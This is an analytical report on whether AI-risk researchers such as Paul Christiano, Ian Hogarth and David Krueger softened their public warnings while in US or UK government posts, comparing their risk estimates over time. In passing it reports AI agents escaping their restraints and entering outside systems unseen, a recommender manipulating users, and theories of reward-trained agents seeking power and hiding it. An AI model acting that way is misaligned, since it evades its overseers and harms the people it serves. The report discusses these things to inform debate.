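Security clearance gives candidates another reason to be careful. The American application form does not ask for social media handles or passwords, but applicants sign an authorisation that covers publicly available posts, according to ClearanceJobs' *Social media is not off the table for polygraph exams* (2025). Alfred Bullard, an army security officer quoted in an article on the National Guard's website, says investigators look for signs of character, trustworthiness and reliability, and for foreign contacts, but he does not list the belief that AI could kill everyone. The Washington Center's *Your Roadmap to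 a Career in National Security* advises students to delete "inappropriate content" six to twelve months before applying, and also to stop using illegal drugs and reduce their debts. *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, written for people interested in effective altruism, also warns readers against using drugs that are illegal under federal law, even where a state allows them.

All of this would apply equally to someone who wanted to analyse missile programmes. Still, an applicant cannot know how an investigator will read an old post about the end of the world, and she can easily delete it. 80,000 Hours is also less encouraging about defence and intelligence work than about policy jobs in general. In a career review summary that appears alongside its *Earning to give*, it warns that many national security roles "limit your lifestyle and personal expression". That could include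 public warnings about AI, but also many other things.

Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. The 80,000 Hours review of government jobs does not advise candidates to hide their ties to the movement, but some people in it have done so because they feared for their policy careers. An adviser who thought concealment wise might well say so only in private, since published advice to hide one's beliefs from a government employer would embarrass everyone involved. The public guides are therefore weak evidence that candidates speak freely, though they do count against the idea that advisers openly train candidates to be mild.

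These guides were written for Washington, and British hiring may work differently. In Britain, a public record on catastrophic risk need not prevent an appointment. A guest on an 80,000 Hours podcast discussed engineered pandemics in January 2026 and later went on secondment to the UK government. 80,000 Hours kept the episode online and added a note that the views were his own. He may not have been seeking a post when he recorded it, so the case shows little about how candidates behave.

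### The objections to Paul Christiano

The best-known attempt to block an AI risk researcher took place in March 2024. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to the US AI Safety Institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should be a priority) would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without telling staff. The order reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

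VentureBeat's sourcing was thin. It relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous, and did not say whether any of them worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. It asked Raimondo, Christiano and the safety institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment, but published the story without a reply from any of them.

The only expert named in the story was Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also sympathised with NIST scientists, who have a tradition of careful measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical dangers. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it was going to drive out her best people.

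She appointed Christiano the following month. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him Head of AI Safety, and NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* described a job designing and running tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. Ars Technica then looked for NIST employees who had publicly said they might leave and found none. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had resigned.

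The episode is poor evidence that the American government chose mild people. If the report was right, the objectors failed to stop Christiano's appointment. They also objected more to his associations, and how these might affect his judgement, than to how forcefully he spoke in public. A researcher with the same associations who had never said anything alarming in public might have met the same resistance.

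The dispute could also have made Christiano more cautious, since he would have started work knowing that some colleagues reportedly doubted his objectivity. That would have given him good reason to talk about measurements and leave out his fears. Researchers considering a government job could read the story and decide to mention effective altruism less often. Both effects are plausible, but the reporting on his appointment contains no direct evidence of either.

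### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he was gone within days. Accounts differ on whether he had properly started. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), summarising a Washington Post report, says he began on a Monday and left that Thursday under pressure from the White House. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that he was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. Her article in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, originally said Burns would leave CAISI, but the site later changed it.

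MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats the Post's anonymously sourced report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. Slashdot summarised the same report, so its summary and MeriTalk's article do not confirm each other. The Commerce official who spoke to Mitchell did not give Burns's time at Anthropic as a reason. The official only thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

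Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. The White House might have objected to any former Anthropic employee running the centre that tests Anthropic's models, even one who saw no risk of extinction from AI. Burns had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but so had Christiano, who remained an adviser at the centre under the same administration. Alarm about AI evidently didn't disqualify someone from every job there, although a director attracts more attention than an adviser.

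The removal could still have produced an unintended selection effect. Anthropic employs many people who worry about catastrophic risk, so a government that avoids its former staff will also turn away some of the most worried candidates, whatever its reasons. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV. From outside, this looks the same as if the government had replaced an AI risk researcher with a conventional science administrator because it preferred milder views.

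Burns is a useful comparison because the department was willing to hire him but he hardly served. His later public statements give some idea of how an appointee might have spoken without the job. He is only one person, though, and his dismissal may have affected what he says.

Fall resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason when it confirmed his departure on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in April the department's spokesman had announced him simply as "the next Director". NDTV noted that the White House had recently left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. That might frustrate any director, but NDTV did not report it as his reason for resigning. The department said it expected to name a successor within weeks, but had not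 done so by November, according to ABC News.

Fall was not known for warning about AI before he took the post, so his departure is not a case of moderation. It matters mainly because it might influence later candidates. Anyone considering the job after July 2026 could see that one director had lasted days and the next a few months, and might conclude that it was safer to have said nothing controversial, or not to apply.

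### Appointed with alarming statements on record

Several governments have hired people who had publicly voiced fears about AI. When Christiano joined the US institute, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported his podcast remark about a "50/50" chance of doom. British ministers made Ian Hogarth chair of their taskforce soon after he published an essay calling for a slowdown, and all six main appointees had signed the extinction statement. So neither country can have had a rule at the time against appointing anyone who had warned of extinction.

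Ministers may even have wanted people well known for worrying about AI, because hiring one in 2023 could make a government more credible on AI safety. Such hiring would also create a false impression of moderation. If a striking essay brings someone to a minister's attention, her writing in the following year will probably be less striking whatever job she takes, because few people produce their most memorable work twice in a row. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is especially easy to mistake for moderation in Hogarth's case, because his best-known warning came just before his appointment.

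A list of alarmed people who got jobs cannot show how many others were turned away. Suppose 30 signatories of the extinction statement and 10 equally qualified non-signatories applied for posts, and the government appointed six signatories and five non-signatories. Most of those appointed would be signatories, but only 20% of the signatories who applied would have succeeded, compared with 50% of the non-signatories, so the government would have selected strongly against signatories.

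To measure this properly, researchers would need to know who applied or was approached for each vacancy, how far each person got, and why officials rejected them or they withdrew. They would also need the candidates' dated public statements from well before the vacancy arose, including deleted ones, some of which web archives may have kept. They could then compare outspoken and mild candidates with similar qualifications. Governments normally keep applications confidential, but researchers could ask the signatories of the 2023 statements whether they had sought a government post, when they first considered it, and whether they had changed or deleted anything as a result. Such a survey could also reach people who never applied because they assumed their past statements had ruled them out.

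## What did Paul Christiano say before and during his US government service?

Paul Christiano published numerical estimates of the danger from AI about a year before he joined the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026, while still an adviser at its successor, CAISI, he published new estimates. That makes him the best case for comparing one person's statements before and during government service. But he said little in public between the two, and he released the second set as he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Any change in what he said could be due to the government, OpenAI, or what AI systems had done in the meantime.

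### His warnings before 2024

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center. Filan (2021) interviewed him that December for a specialist podcast on existential risk from AI. In June 2022, Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone. Christiano agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also thought the world might well respond unproductively even if everyone accepted the risk was real.

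In April 2023 Christiano reached a wider audience on Bankless, which normally covers cryptocurrency and financial independence, as Hoffman explained in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*. Fortune (2023) quoted his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He added that the chance of "doom" might rise to 50-50 shortly after AI reached human level, and TechRadar put only that figure in its headline. TechRadar's article, *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, also quoted him as holding a "little bit less of an extreme view" than Yudkowsky on how quickly AI would transform the world.

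Christiano then wrote a post explaining his estimates in more detail, largely because some people had misinterpreted the numbers from a podcast. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that diagrams his estimates, splits this into a 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build and a 7% chance of a later takeover by even smarter systems that AI builds.

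Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounted for 11 of those points and other causes for 9. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years. That figure includes a 22% chance of takeover, whether or not most people die, and the 9 points for deaths from other causes. The remaining 15 points must cover bad futures in which AI does not take over and most people survive.

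Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too literally. He said they had "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without new evidence. Only the 15% figure had much to do with his job, and he advised people not to defer even to that. By "most humans" he meant more than half. He thought some people might well survive a takeover, because AI systems might care about humans a little.

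All these estimates assumed that people would try to reduce the danger. In the comments on the post, he put the risk of takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% otherwise. If nobody ever tried, he thought eventual takeover was perhaps 80 to 90% likely. But he had little sympathy for anyone who was confident either that the problem would be real and hard to fix or that it wouldn't.

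### His view of a pause

In an October 2023 essay, Christiano argued that a lasting, global and enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk, but he did not campaign for a halt that year. He thought a pause would be costly and politically difficult, and did not want it to be the only option. He preferred responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to hold back more dangerous models until specified safeguards are in place, and thought these could provide most of the benefit. Such policies could still lead to a pause, since a company that had not built its safeguards in time would have to stop.

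When he wrote this, he was already an unpaid member of the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. That role evidently did not prevent him from discussing a global pause in public, though he was not a full-time official.

Christiano was also milder than many of his colleagues before he took the US government job. In March 2023, the SSC Podcast (2023) listed AI risk estimates from people worried about it. Christiano's was 10 to 20%, compared with about 30% for the average person working on AI alignment and more than 90% for Yudkowsky. The ranking is rough because the people listed were not all answering the same question. But if Christiano seemed less alarming in office than a typical alignment researcher, the difference would partly be a selection effect, because it already existed in 2023.

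### Quiet years in government

Christiano started as Head of AI Safety at the US institute in April 2024 and later became an adviser. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement omits when he changed roles, whether he is paid and how many hours he works, all of which could affect how freely he can speak.

Reports differ on whether he was still in the post when he joined the board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* says that he "served" at the centre, which suggests he had left. The OpenAI Foundation says he "is" an adviser there and lists the matters from which he will recuse himself, which he would hardly need to do if he had left. Axios also says he is joining the boards of both OpenAI and its non-profit, while the Foundation says, more precisely, that he will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

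Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI board set off an argument on the forum where he had posted his 2023 estimates. One commenter recalled that he had largely stopped commenting there around the time he joined the government, and had also gone quiet on the internal chat of Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers. Posting records from a related site, the Effective Altruism Forum, partly support this. His profile there showed 278 comments in both August 2025 and July 2026, with the same comment at the top. The page was still updating, since readers' votes on his old comments raised his score from 3,572 to 3,596 over that period.

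He therefore seems to have posted nothing new on that forum for about eleven months. The profile doesn't show when he stopped, because it gives only a running total. His newest comment mentions a repayment that the Alignment Research Center made in November 2023, so he wrote it that month or later. He may have stopped around April 2024, or a few months earlier or later.

The forum comments are also weak evidence of whether he was holding back warnings. In the most recent ones, he discusses a survey of AI researchers, the effect of creatine on intelligence, the taste of plant-based burgers and the cost of nuclear power. If he stopped writing comments like these, the public missed few warnings about AI.

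His best-known statements about risk suggest a similar gap. They include the 2021 interview, the 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, and several interviews and posts from 2023, but nothing as prominent from his first two years at the institute. This list covers only statements that attracted attention, so it could easily omit a talk or a short interview. Two theoretical papers from the Alignment Research Center still listed him as an author in the autumn of 2024, but the team may have done much of the work before he left, and neither paper was a public warning.

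The quiet period began long before officials halted CAISI's reports in June 2026, so that order cannot be the main explanation.

### The statement of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

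His argument begins with AI systems that can do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could easily take from several months to several years. Once the research was fully automated, each improvement in AI would also provide more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought this feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in the nearly ten years since the introduction of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected the result to be superintelligent AI.

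He then wrote that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for success, which teaches the agents to obtain as much reward as they can. In theory, this could lead an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents had shown the danger was more than theoretical. Rapid progress would make it worse, because researchers would face a harder alignment problem while the consequences of failure became more serious. If developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

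He thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries. The steps he said companies could take by themselves included sharing evidence about risks, agreeing on safety standards, and "slowing development as necessary". This is at most mild, conditional advocacy for a pause, since he did not ask any government to order a halt. It is no stronger than what he wrote in October 2023, when he explicitly discussed a global pause, even though he now described the danger as more urgent.

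The statement also fits US rules on official speech. Christiano published it on his own blog, called it a personal statement and did not mention CAISI. He cited only public incidents, so readers cannot tell whether confidential tests had given him stronger reasons.

Christiano's words in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement were much milder. He said that AI capabilities had advanced very rapidly, that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem", and that he was excited to help, but he did not mention loss of control or anyone dying. Axios quoted only the announcement, while Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quoted the warning from his personal statement. Someone who read only the Axios article would conclude that he had softened a great deal, although his personal statement about the same appointment was far more alarming.

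### Why the figures of 2023 and 2026 cannot be subtracted

In a footnote to the September statement, Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He described the figures as subjective beliefs meant to show roughly how large he thought the problem was, not the output of a precise model. They measure different things from his 2023 estimates of 22% and 46%, so the lower numbers don't necessarily mean he had become less worried.

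| When | Outcome | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, podcast | AI takeover, with many or most humans dead | 10–20% | Not specified |
| April 2023, podcast | "Doom" | Up to 50% | Shortly after human-level AI |
| April 2023, post | AI takeover | 22% | No fixed limit |
| April 2023, post | Most humans die | 20% | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| April 2023, post | Irreversibly damaged future | 46% | Within ten years of powerful AI |
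| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% | Next year |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 15% | Next three years |

Christiano's 2023 forecasts cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives, while his 2026 forecasts cover periods starting on the day he wrote them. A forecast for the next three years therefore depends on both how soon he expects powerful AI to arrive and how dangerous he expects it to be.

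Suppose that loss of control can happen only after powerful AI arrives. If Christiano gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving within three years, his 15% would mean a 30% risk of losing control within that period, given that it arrived (0.15 ÷ 0.50). If he gave it a 90% chance, the risk would be only about 17%. The 22% he gave for takeover in 2023 falls between these results, so we can't tell from the 2026 figure alone whether he thought powerful AI had become more dangerous.

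The estimates also cover different outcomes. The 46% included bad futures without an AI takeover, which the 2026 estimates apparently leave out. "Loss of control" is closer to "takeover", which he put at 22%, but he may not have meant exactly the same thing by the two terms.

Another of his 2023 forecasts roughly shows how his beliefs about the near future changed. In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures a star's energy. If one treats his 22% as the chance of takeover once such AI exists, his implied risk of takeover by 2030 was about 3% (0.15 × 0.22). In 2026 he gave 15% for a period ending in September 2029.

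That is about five times as high for a similar period. The calculation is crude, because a less capable AI might take over and because he did not intend his numbers to be multiplied this way. But the gap is large enough to suggest that he had become more worried about this decade, at least partly because he expected powerful AI sooner. The 2026 figures also imply that the annual risk will grow. A steady 4% a year would add up to about 11.5% over three years, so reaching 15% requires an average of nearly 6% a year in the second and third years.

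His wording also became a little less tentative. In 2023 he said he had very little idea how serious the problem of takeover would be. In 2026 he wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently. Some of this difference may come from the 2026 claim being conditional, since in 2023 he already thought takeover likely if nobody ever tried to prevent it.

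### The argument about his tone

Christiano also posted his September statement on the forum where he had published his 2023 estimates, adding notes on how he would communicate in public. According to commenters, he had said his tone was softer because he was now a director. This account is second-hand and concerns his role at OpenAI, not his government post, but if accurate, it would be an unusually direct admission of softening.

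One commenter found the admission funny. In this person's view, Christiano had built his career partly on respectable writing that avoided alarming rhetoric and offered an optimistic counterweight to people sounding the alarm. The commenter thought he had now chosen to soften his writing further, just after front-page stories about AI agents committing crimes and Bernie Sanders's announcement of a bill to ban superintelligence.

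Another commenter disagreed and found the statement starker than Christiano's earlier writing. They accepted that being a director might have softened it, but thought that other influences, such as how close the danger had come, could have made it harsher overall. Both commenters could be right, because the first was comparing the statement with what Christiano might have written if he had not joined the board, and the second with what he had written before.

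The comparison with his earlier statements is easier to check, and it supports the second commenter. "Most people could die" is about as strong as his podcast remark about "many, most humans dead", and in 2023 he had not said that the danger was so close. His own account is the best evidence of what he would have written without the directorship, although he might not know exactly how much he held back.

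They also disagreed about whether Christiano had ever been an optimistic counterweight. The doubter eventually agreed that he had probably been one within the AI safety community, where Yudkowsky represented the pessimists, but not in the wider public debate. To most Bankless listeners, a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover that killed many or most people would hardly have sounded optimistic. Someone in the same discussion quoted an essay he had first published in 2016, in which he said he was "extremely unhappy" with a significant risk of trouble. People who remember Christiano as reassuring may remember his disagreements with Yudkowsky more clearly than his own estimates.

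Other participants were more interested in his choice of employer than in his tone. One took his appointment as a sign that AI companies had captured the field of AI safety, while another thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to work inside powerful institutions.

### The agreement he signed when he left OpenAI

A restriction from before his government service came up in the same discussion. A reader asked whether Christiano, when he left OpenAI in 2021, had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He replied that he had not addressed the question publicly before, and gave a timeline of events.

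Another reader then said that OpenAI's standard agreement went further, because former employees also promised for life not to interfere with the company's relationships with staff, investors and suppliers, and could lose the value of their shares if they revealed the agreement. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, but rejected the legal and practical analysis that the reader relied on. He said he owned no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and still owned none. The person who had first taken his silence about the agreement as a bad sign found his explanation reasonable.

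His statements from 2021 to 2023 therefore do not show what he would have said without any restrictions. He could predict an AI takeover without criticising OpenAI, so the agreement probably had little effect on his estimates of risk. But it could have discouraged him from saying that OpenAI was handling the risk badly, and he may have held back such criticism before he had any post at the American institute.

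In May 2024, a month after he joined the institute, OpenAI said it would release most former employees from these promises. This weakened one reason for him to stay quiet about the company, just as his new government job gave him others. In September 2026, when he was about to help oversee OpenAI, he wrote that the company was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular.

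### What could have caused the changes

Government service plausibly explains Christiano's quietness after April 2024. The timing roughly fits, and the rules on official speech would have given him reasons to be careful. But the evidence is thin, consisting of one commenter's memory and part of one forum profile. He could also have become busier or grown tired of arguing online at about the same time.

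Christiano's advisory post did not prevent him from warning in September that most people could die, but this does not show what he could have said as Head of AI Safety in 2024. By September 2026, his recusals made people less likely to think he was speaking for CAISI about OpenAI.

Joining the OpenAI Foundation's board probably gave Christiano a reason to break his silence, since people would want to know why a well-known critic of the industry's safeguards was joining a company's governing body. It also appears to have made him choose milder words. If the statement is softer than he would have liked, the directorship is a better supported explanation than his federal post, because he reportedly gave it as the reason in his own notes.

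The events of 2026 best explain why he sounded more worried. He cited the recent growth in AI capabilities, the continuing difficulty of alignment and the incidents involving AI agents. According to Ammon News, the agents broke out of their restraints and entered outside computer systems without the knowledge of OpenAI's researchers. These developments would have given him strong reasons to revise his estimates wherever he worked.

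People inside the AI companies had also begun to express alarm more openly. The day before Christiano published his statement, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at what he saw as irresponsible AI development. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* presented Coxon's resignation and Christiano's appointment as opposite responses to the same worry. OpenAI must have arranged a board appointment more than a day in advance, so the resignation is unlikely to have influenced Christiano's decision to join, though it could have affected how he explained it.

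The 2026 open letter from AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, was another sign of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. His essay appeared on 12 September, three days after Christiano's statement, so it could not have prompted the statement. But it suggests that when Christiano spoke, even the head of an AI company could talk about slowing down.

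OpenAI's leaders had also made the subject easier to raise. Christiano praised a recent post by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and wrote that many of OpenAI's researchers and leaders doubted that rapid self-improvement by AI was compatible with safe development. As a new director, Christiano took less of a risk by repeating a concern the chief scientist had already published than he would have in 2023. His bluntness in September 2026 may therefore partly reflect a change in what people at AI companies could comfortably say, as well as a change in his own beliefs.

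## What did the British appointees say before, during and after service?

Christiano gave numerical estimates before and during his government service, but the record of the four British appointees contains almost none. Their jobs also differed greatly. Ian Hogarth was an unpaid chair who remained a partner in an investment fund, and David Krueger was a Cambridge academic who helped set up the taskforce's research. Geoffrey Irving left industry to become UK AISI's chief scientist, while Jade Leung became its chief technology officer and later the Prime Minister's adviser. Only Krueger is known to have left government and talked about it since.

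### Hogarth's essay of April 2023

Hogarth's warning appeared in the Financial Times about two months before he became chair. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), he recalled a dinner in London that February, where he asked a researcher how far away artificial general intelligence was. The term usually means a computer system that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can. The researcher said it was possible "from now onwards". At home, Hogarth thought about his four-year-old son and became angry that a few private companies could make decisions that might affect all life on Earth.

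He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. He wrote that nobody had built one yet, but that it could escape human control and "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He also wrote that the companies trying to build it did not know how to do so safely. Research for his 2021 *State of AI* report had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment at the main laboratories. They made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's.

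Hogarth said he had signed the pause letter because he saw it as a valuable first step towards slowing the race, but his own proposals went much further than a six-month pause. In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts could try to build God-like AI inside a sealed, highly secure facility. Any other attempt would be illegal, and nothing could leave the facility for commercial use until it was provably safe. He compared this with the strict rules on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities. Authorities have sometimes halted such research after laboratory accidents. He also wanted a practical plan to turn the leading companies into something like Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory.

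He thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced hardware. He urged officials in the meantime to question AI leaders under oath and ask for a complete record of the security problems they had found.

Someone reposted the essay on a forum, where one reader complained that "God-like AI" was sensational and gave critics an easy target. Another thought it was short and accurate. If Hogarth stopped using the phrase in office, he may simply have come to agree with the first reader, so the phrase matters less than what he said about the danger and the remedy.

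### What Hogarth said as chair

Hogarth continued to speak publicly after he took the job in June 2023. In a BBC interview the following month, mostly about employment, he said there would be "winners or losers on a global basis", according to a reprint in The Financial Gazette, *‘Inevitable’ jobs will be more automated, says new AI adviser*. Verdict's *Protecting British jobs from AI becoming increasingly difficult, warns UK AI head* reported that he also refused to dismiss experts' warnings that AI could become an existential threat. That is a weaker position than he took in April, when he made the warning himself, although the wording is Verdict's and not his.

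By September, Hogarth was saying that the taskforce would prioritise research into near-term risks, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), which noted the contrast with his essay. His examples were coding tools that could also help people carry out cyberattacks, and AI that made dangerous pathogens easier to design. He mentioned both risks in a Financial Times interview, quoted in Electronic Specifier's *Government tech tsar warns of AI cyber threat to NHS*, and warned that an AI-assisted attack on the health service could cause as much disruption as Covid-19.

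Hogarth wrote the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) in the first person and began it with cyber and biological threats. He did not mention extinction or call for a pause.

The report's list of partners shows more of his concerns. One partner, ARC Evals, tested whether AI models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, which would be an early sign of a possible loss of control. Another, the Center for AI Safety, had organised the extinction statement. Hogarth was therefore funding, or at least arranging, work on the danger he had described in April, while presenting the taskforce to the public mainly as a defence against hackers and bioterrorists.

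On 12 September he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The transcript, *Large language models* (2023), makes an unusually good comparison with the essay because he spoke only five months after the essay and used several of the same facts and examples.

| Subject | Essay, April 2023 | In office, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train AI | Up 100 million times in ten years | Same figure |
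| Investment in building superintelligent AI | From $23 million in 2012 to $20 billion in 2023 | From $20 million to $20 billion in a decade |
| Main danger | Obsolescence or destruction of the human race | Cyberattacks and biological attacks |
| Gain-of-function research | A model for restricting God-like AI | A reason for caution about releasing models openly |
| The race | Governments should slow it | Companies and countries are racing, and open release could speed things up |
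| Checking the companies | Question their leaders under oath | Build a government team to test their models |

He kept most of his evidence but drew more modest conclusions from it. In April he cited the growth in computing as a reason for governments to restrict hardware by the end of the year. In September he expected computing to grow up to another million-fold within a decade, and used this to argue that AI was "underhyped".

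He still worried that AI was advancing too fast. When a peer asked about open models, which anyone can download and modify, he said AI capabilities had "run ahead of our ability to make them safe". He thought open release could make this worse by accelerating the field. In April the same worry had led him to call for a slowdown, but now he asked only for "a thoughtful and nuanced way forward" on open models.

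He had also become more discreet about the companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised the government early or priority access to their models, but when TIME asked what access the taskforce had obtained, he declined to say. He may have been protecting a negotiation, but in April, before he joined the government, he had advised people in government to make the companies disclose more.

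### Why Hogarth's language became milder

The questions he faced explain part of the difference. The Lords inquiry covered the next three years, and its chair asked witnesses to concentrate on the here and now. When Baroness Harding, a committee member, pressed him to look beyond national security, she meant ethics and the protection of vulnerable people rather than superintelligence, and she pointed out that his advisory board included no ethicist. Someone defending a focus on bioterrorism against the charge that it is too narrow has little reason to bring up the end of humanity.

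The taskforce also had to start with dangers it could test. Researchers can measure how much a current model helps with a cyberattack, but nobody has built a God-like AI for them to test. Hogarth told the committee that trying to do everything at once usually means doing nothing. A new team with ten experienced researchers could hardly have studied every risk.

These reasons explain his choice of research better than they explain his silence on slowing down. He could have told the Lords that he still wanted the race slowed, even though his team was working on something else. The rules on official speech probably discouraged him, since ministers had not adopted that policy and he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

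Money is a less likely explanation. Hogarth owned a small stake in Anthropic, and after his appointment he agreed to sell shares in companies whose work overlapped with the taskforce's. He told the Lords that selling had been "reasonably expensive" and that there was some "lunacy" in doing it for an unpaid job. If anything, the sales gave him less reason to protect the companies' reputations than he had in April.

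In later progress reports, Hogarth wrote a good deal about building up the AI Safety Institute. In the third, from early 2024, he reported that the institute had begun testing advanced models before their release. He also wrote that 28 countries had agreed at Bletchley that AI "poses significant risks", a milder phrase than the declaration's "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By the fourth, in about May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, compared with one AI researcher in the department when he arrived. No later public statement by him has come to light, and it is unclear whether he still chairs the institute.

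In his first year, Hogarth softened his public statements but kept making them. He stopped mentioning the most alarming outcome and the most demanding remedy, but still cited the supporting facts. There is no sign that he changed his mind. He did not say in any of these statements that the risk of destruction had fallen or that a slowdown would now be a mistake.

### David Krueger's six months

Krueger was explicit about extinction long before he worked for the government. The Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, an undated profile from his Cambridge years, quotes him saying that he went into AI because he worried about its effects on society, "and x-risk in particular" (short for existential risk, such as human extinction). He wrote that people were unprepared for AGI "as a field, society, or species". He considered it an unprecedented problem of global coordination, and thought technical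 research was unlikely to be decisive in solving it.

The taskforce then recruited Krueger to do technical research. In its September 2023 report, Hogarth wrote that Krueger would work with the taskforce "as it scopes its research programme" before the Bletchley summit. Another academic, Yarin Gal of Oxford, had the title of research director. By 1 November Krueger was using that title too, in an interview with the University of Cambridge (2023). He may have been promoted in between, or the September wording may have been loose. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger left in early 2024 after six months, which fits a start in about September.

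The Cambridge interview is the only public statement found from Krueger's time in the taskforce, and it came out on the day the summit opened. In it, he explained that AI models can deceive or manipulate people in pursuit of a goal. In one of his examples, a system had to recommend content that users wanted, and it manipulated the users to make their tastes easier to predict rather than finding better content.

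Cambridge then asked how to prevent harmful AI and stay in control of powerful systems. Krueger first spoke about the need to understand how models learn from limited data, then about the taskforce's work. He sounds more hopeful about research than in his earlier profile, and less concerned with coordination between countries. But a university interviewing one of its own scientists will ask about his science, so this one interview is weak evidence that the post had made him milder.

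Krueger's later statements are far stronger. Mattila reports that he considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a campaigning organisation, to end what he calls the "reckless race to develop superintelligence". He wants international limits on what AI systems can do, enforced mostly by governments, above all those of the United States and China. He has suggested that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

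Halting chip production would go well beyond the six-month pause he supported in 2023 and would affect almost every company that trains or runs large models. It is less clear whether he also thinks extinction is more likely than he did in 2023, because he gave no earlier probability to compare with "more likely than not".

Krueger is blunter about the work itself, and has called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", according to Mattila. Mattila reports this straight after describing the institute, but it is unclear whether Krueger meant the institute's methods or those of AI safety research in general. Mattila calls himself sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and political overreach, so he had no obvious motive to promote Evitable, but he quotes single words without their context.

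Krueger's time in government did not moderate him for long, and two explanations fit this record. He may have seen from the inside how little testing could achieve and left more radical than he arrived. Or the six months may have changed very little, since he already doubted that technical research would be decisive. The second explanation requires fewer assumptions. AI had also advanced a good deal by the time he founded Evitable, and leading a campaign gave him good reason to speak strongly.

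### What Geoffrey Irving says in office

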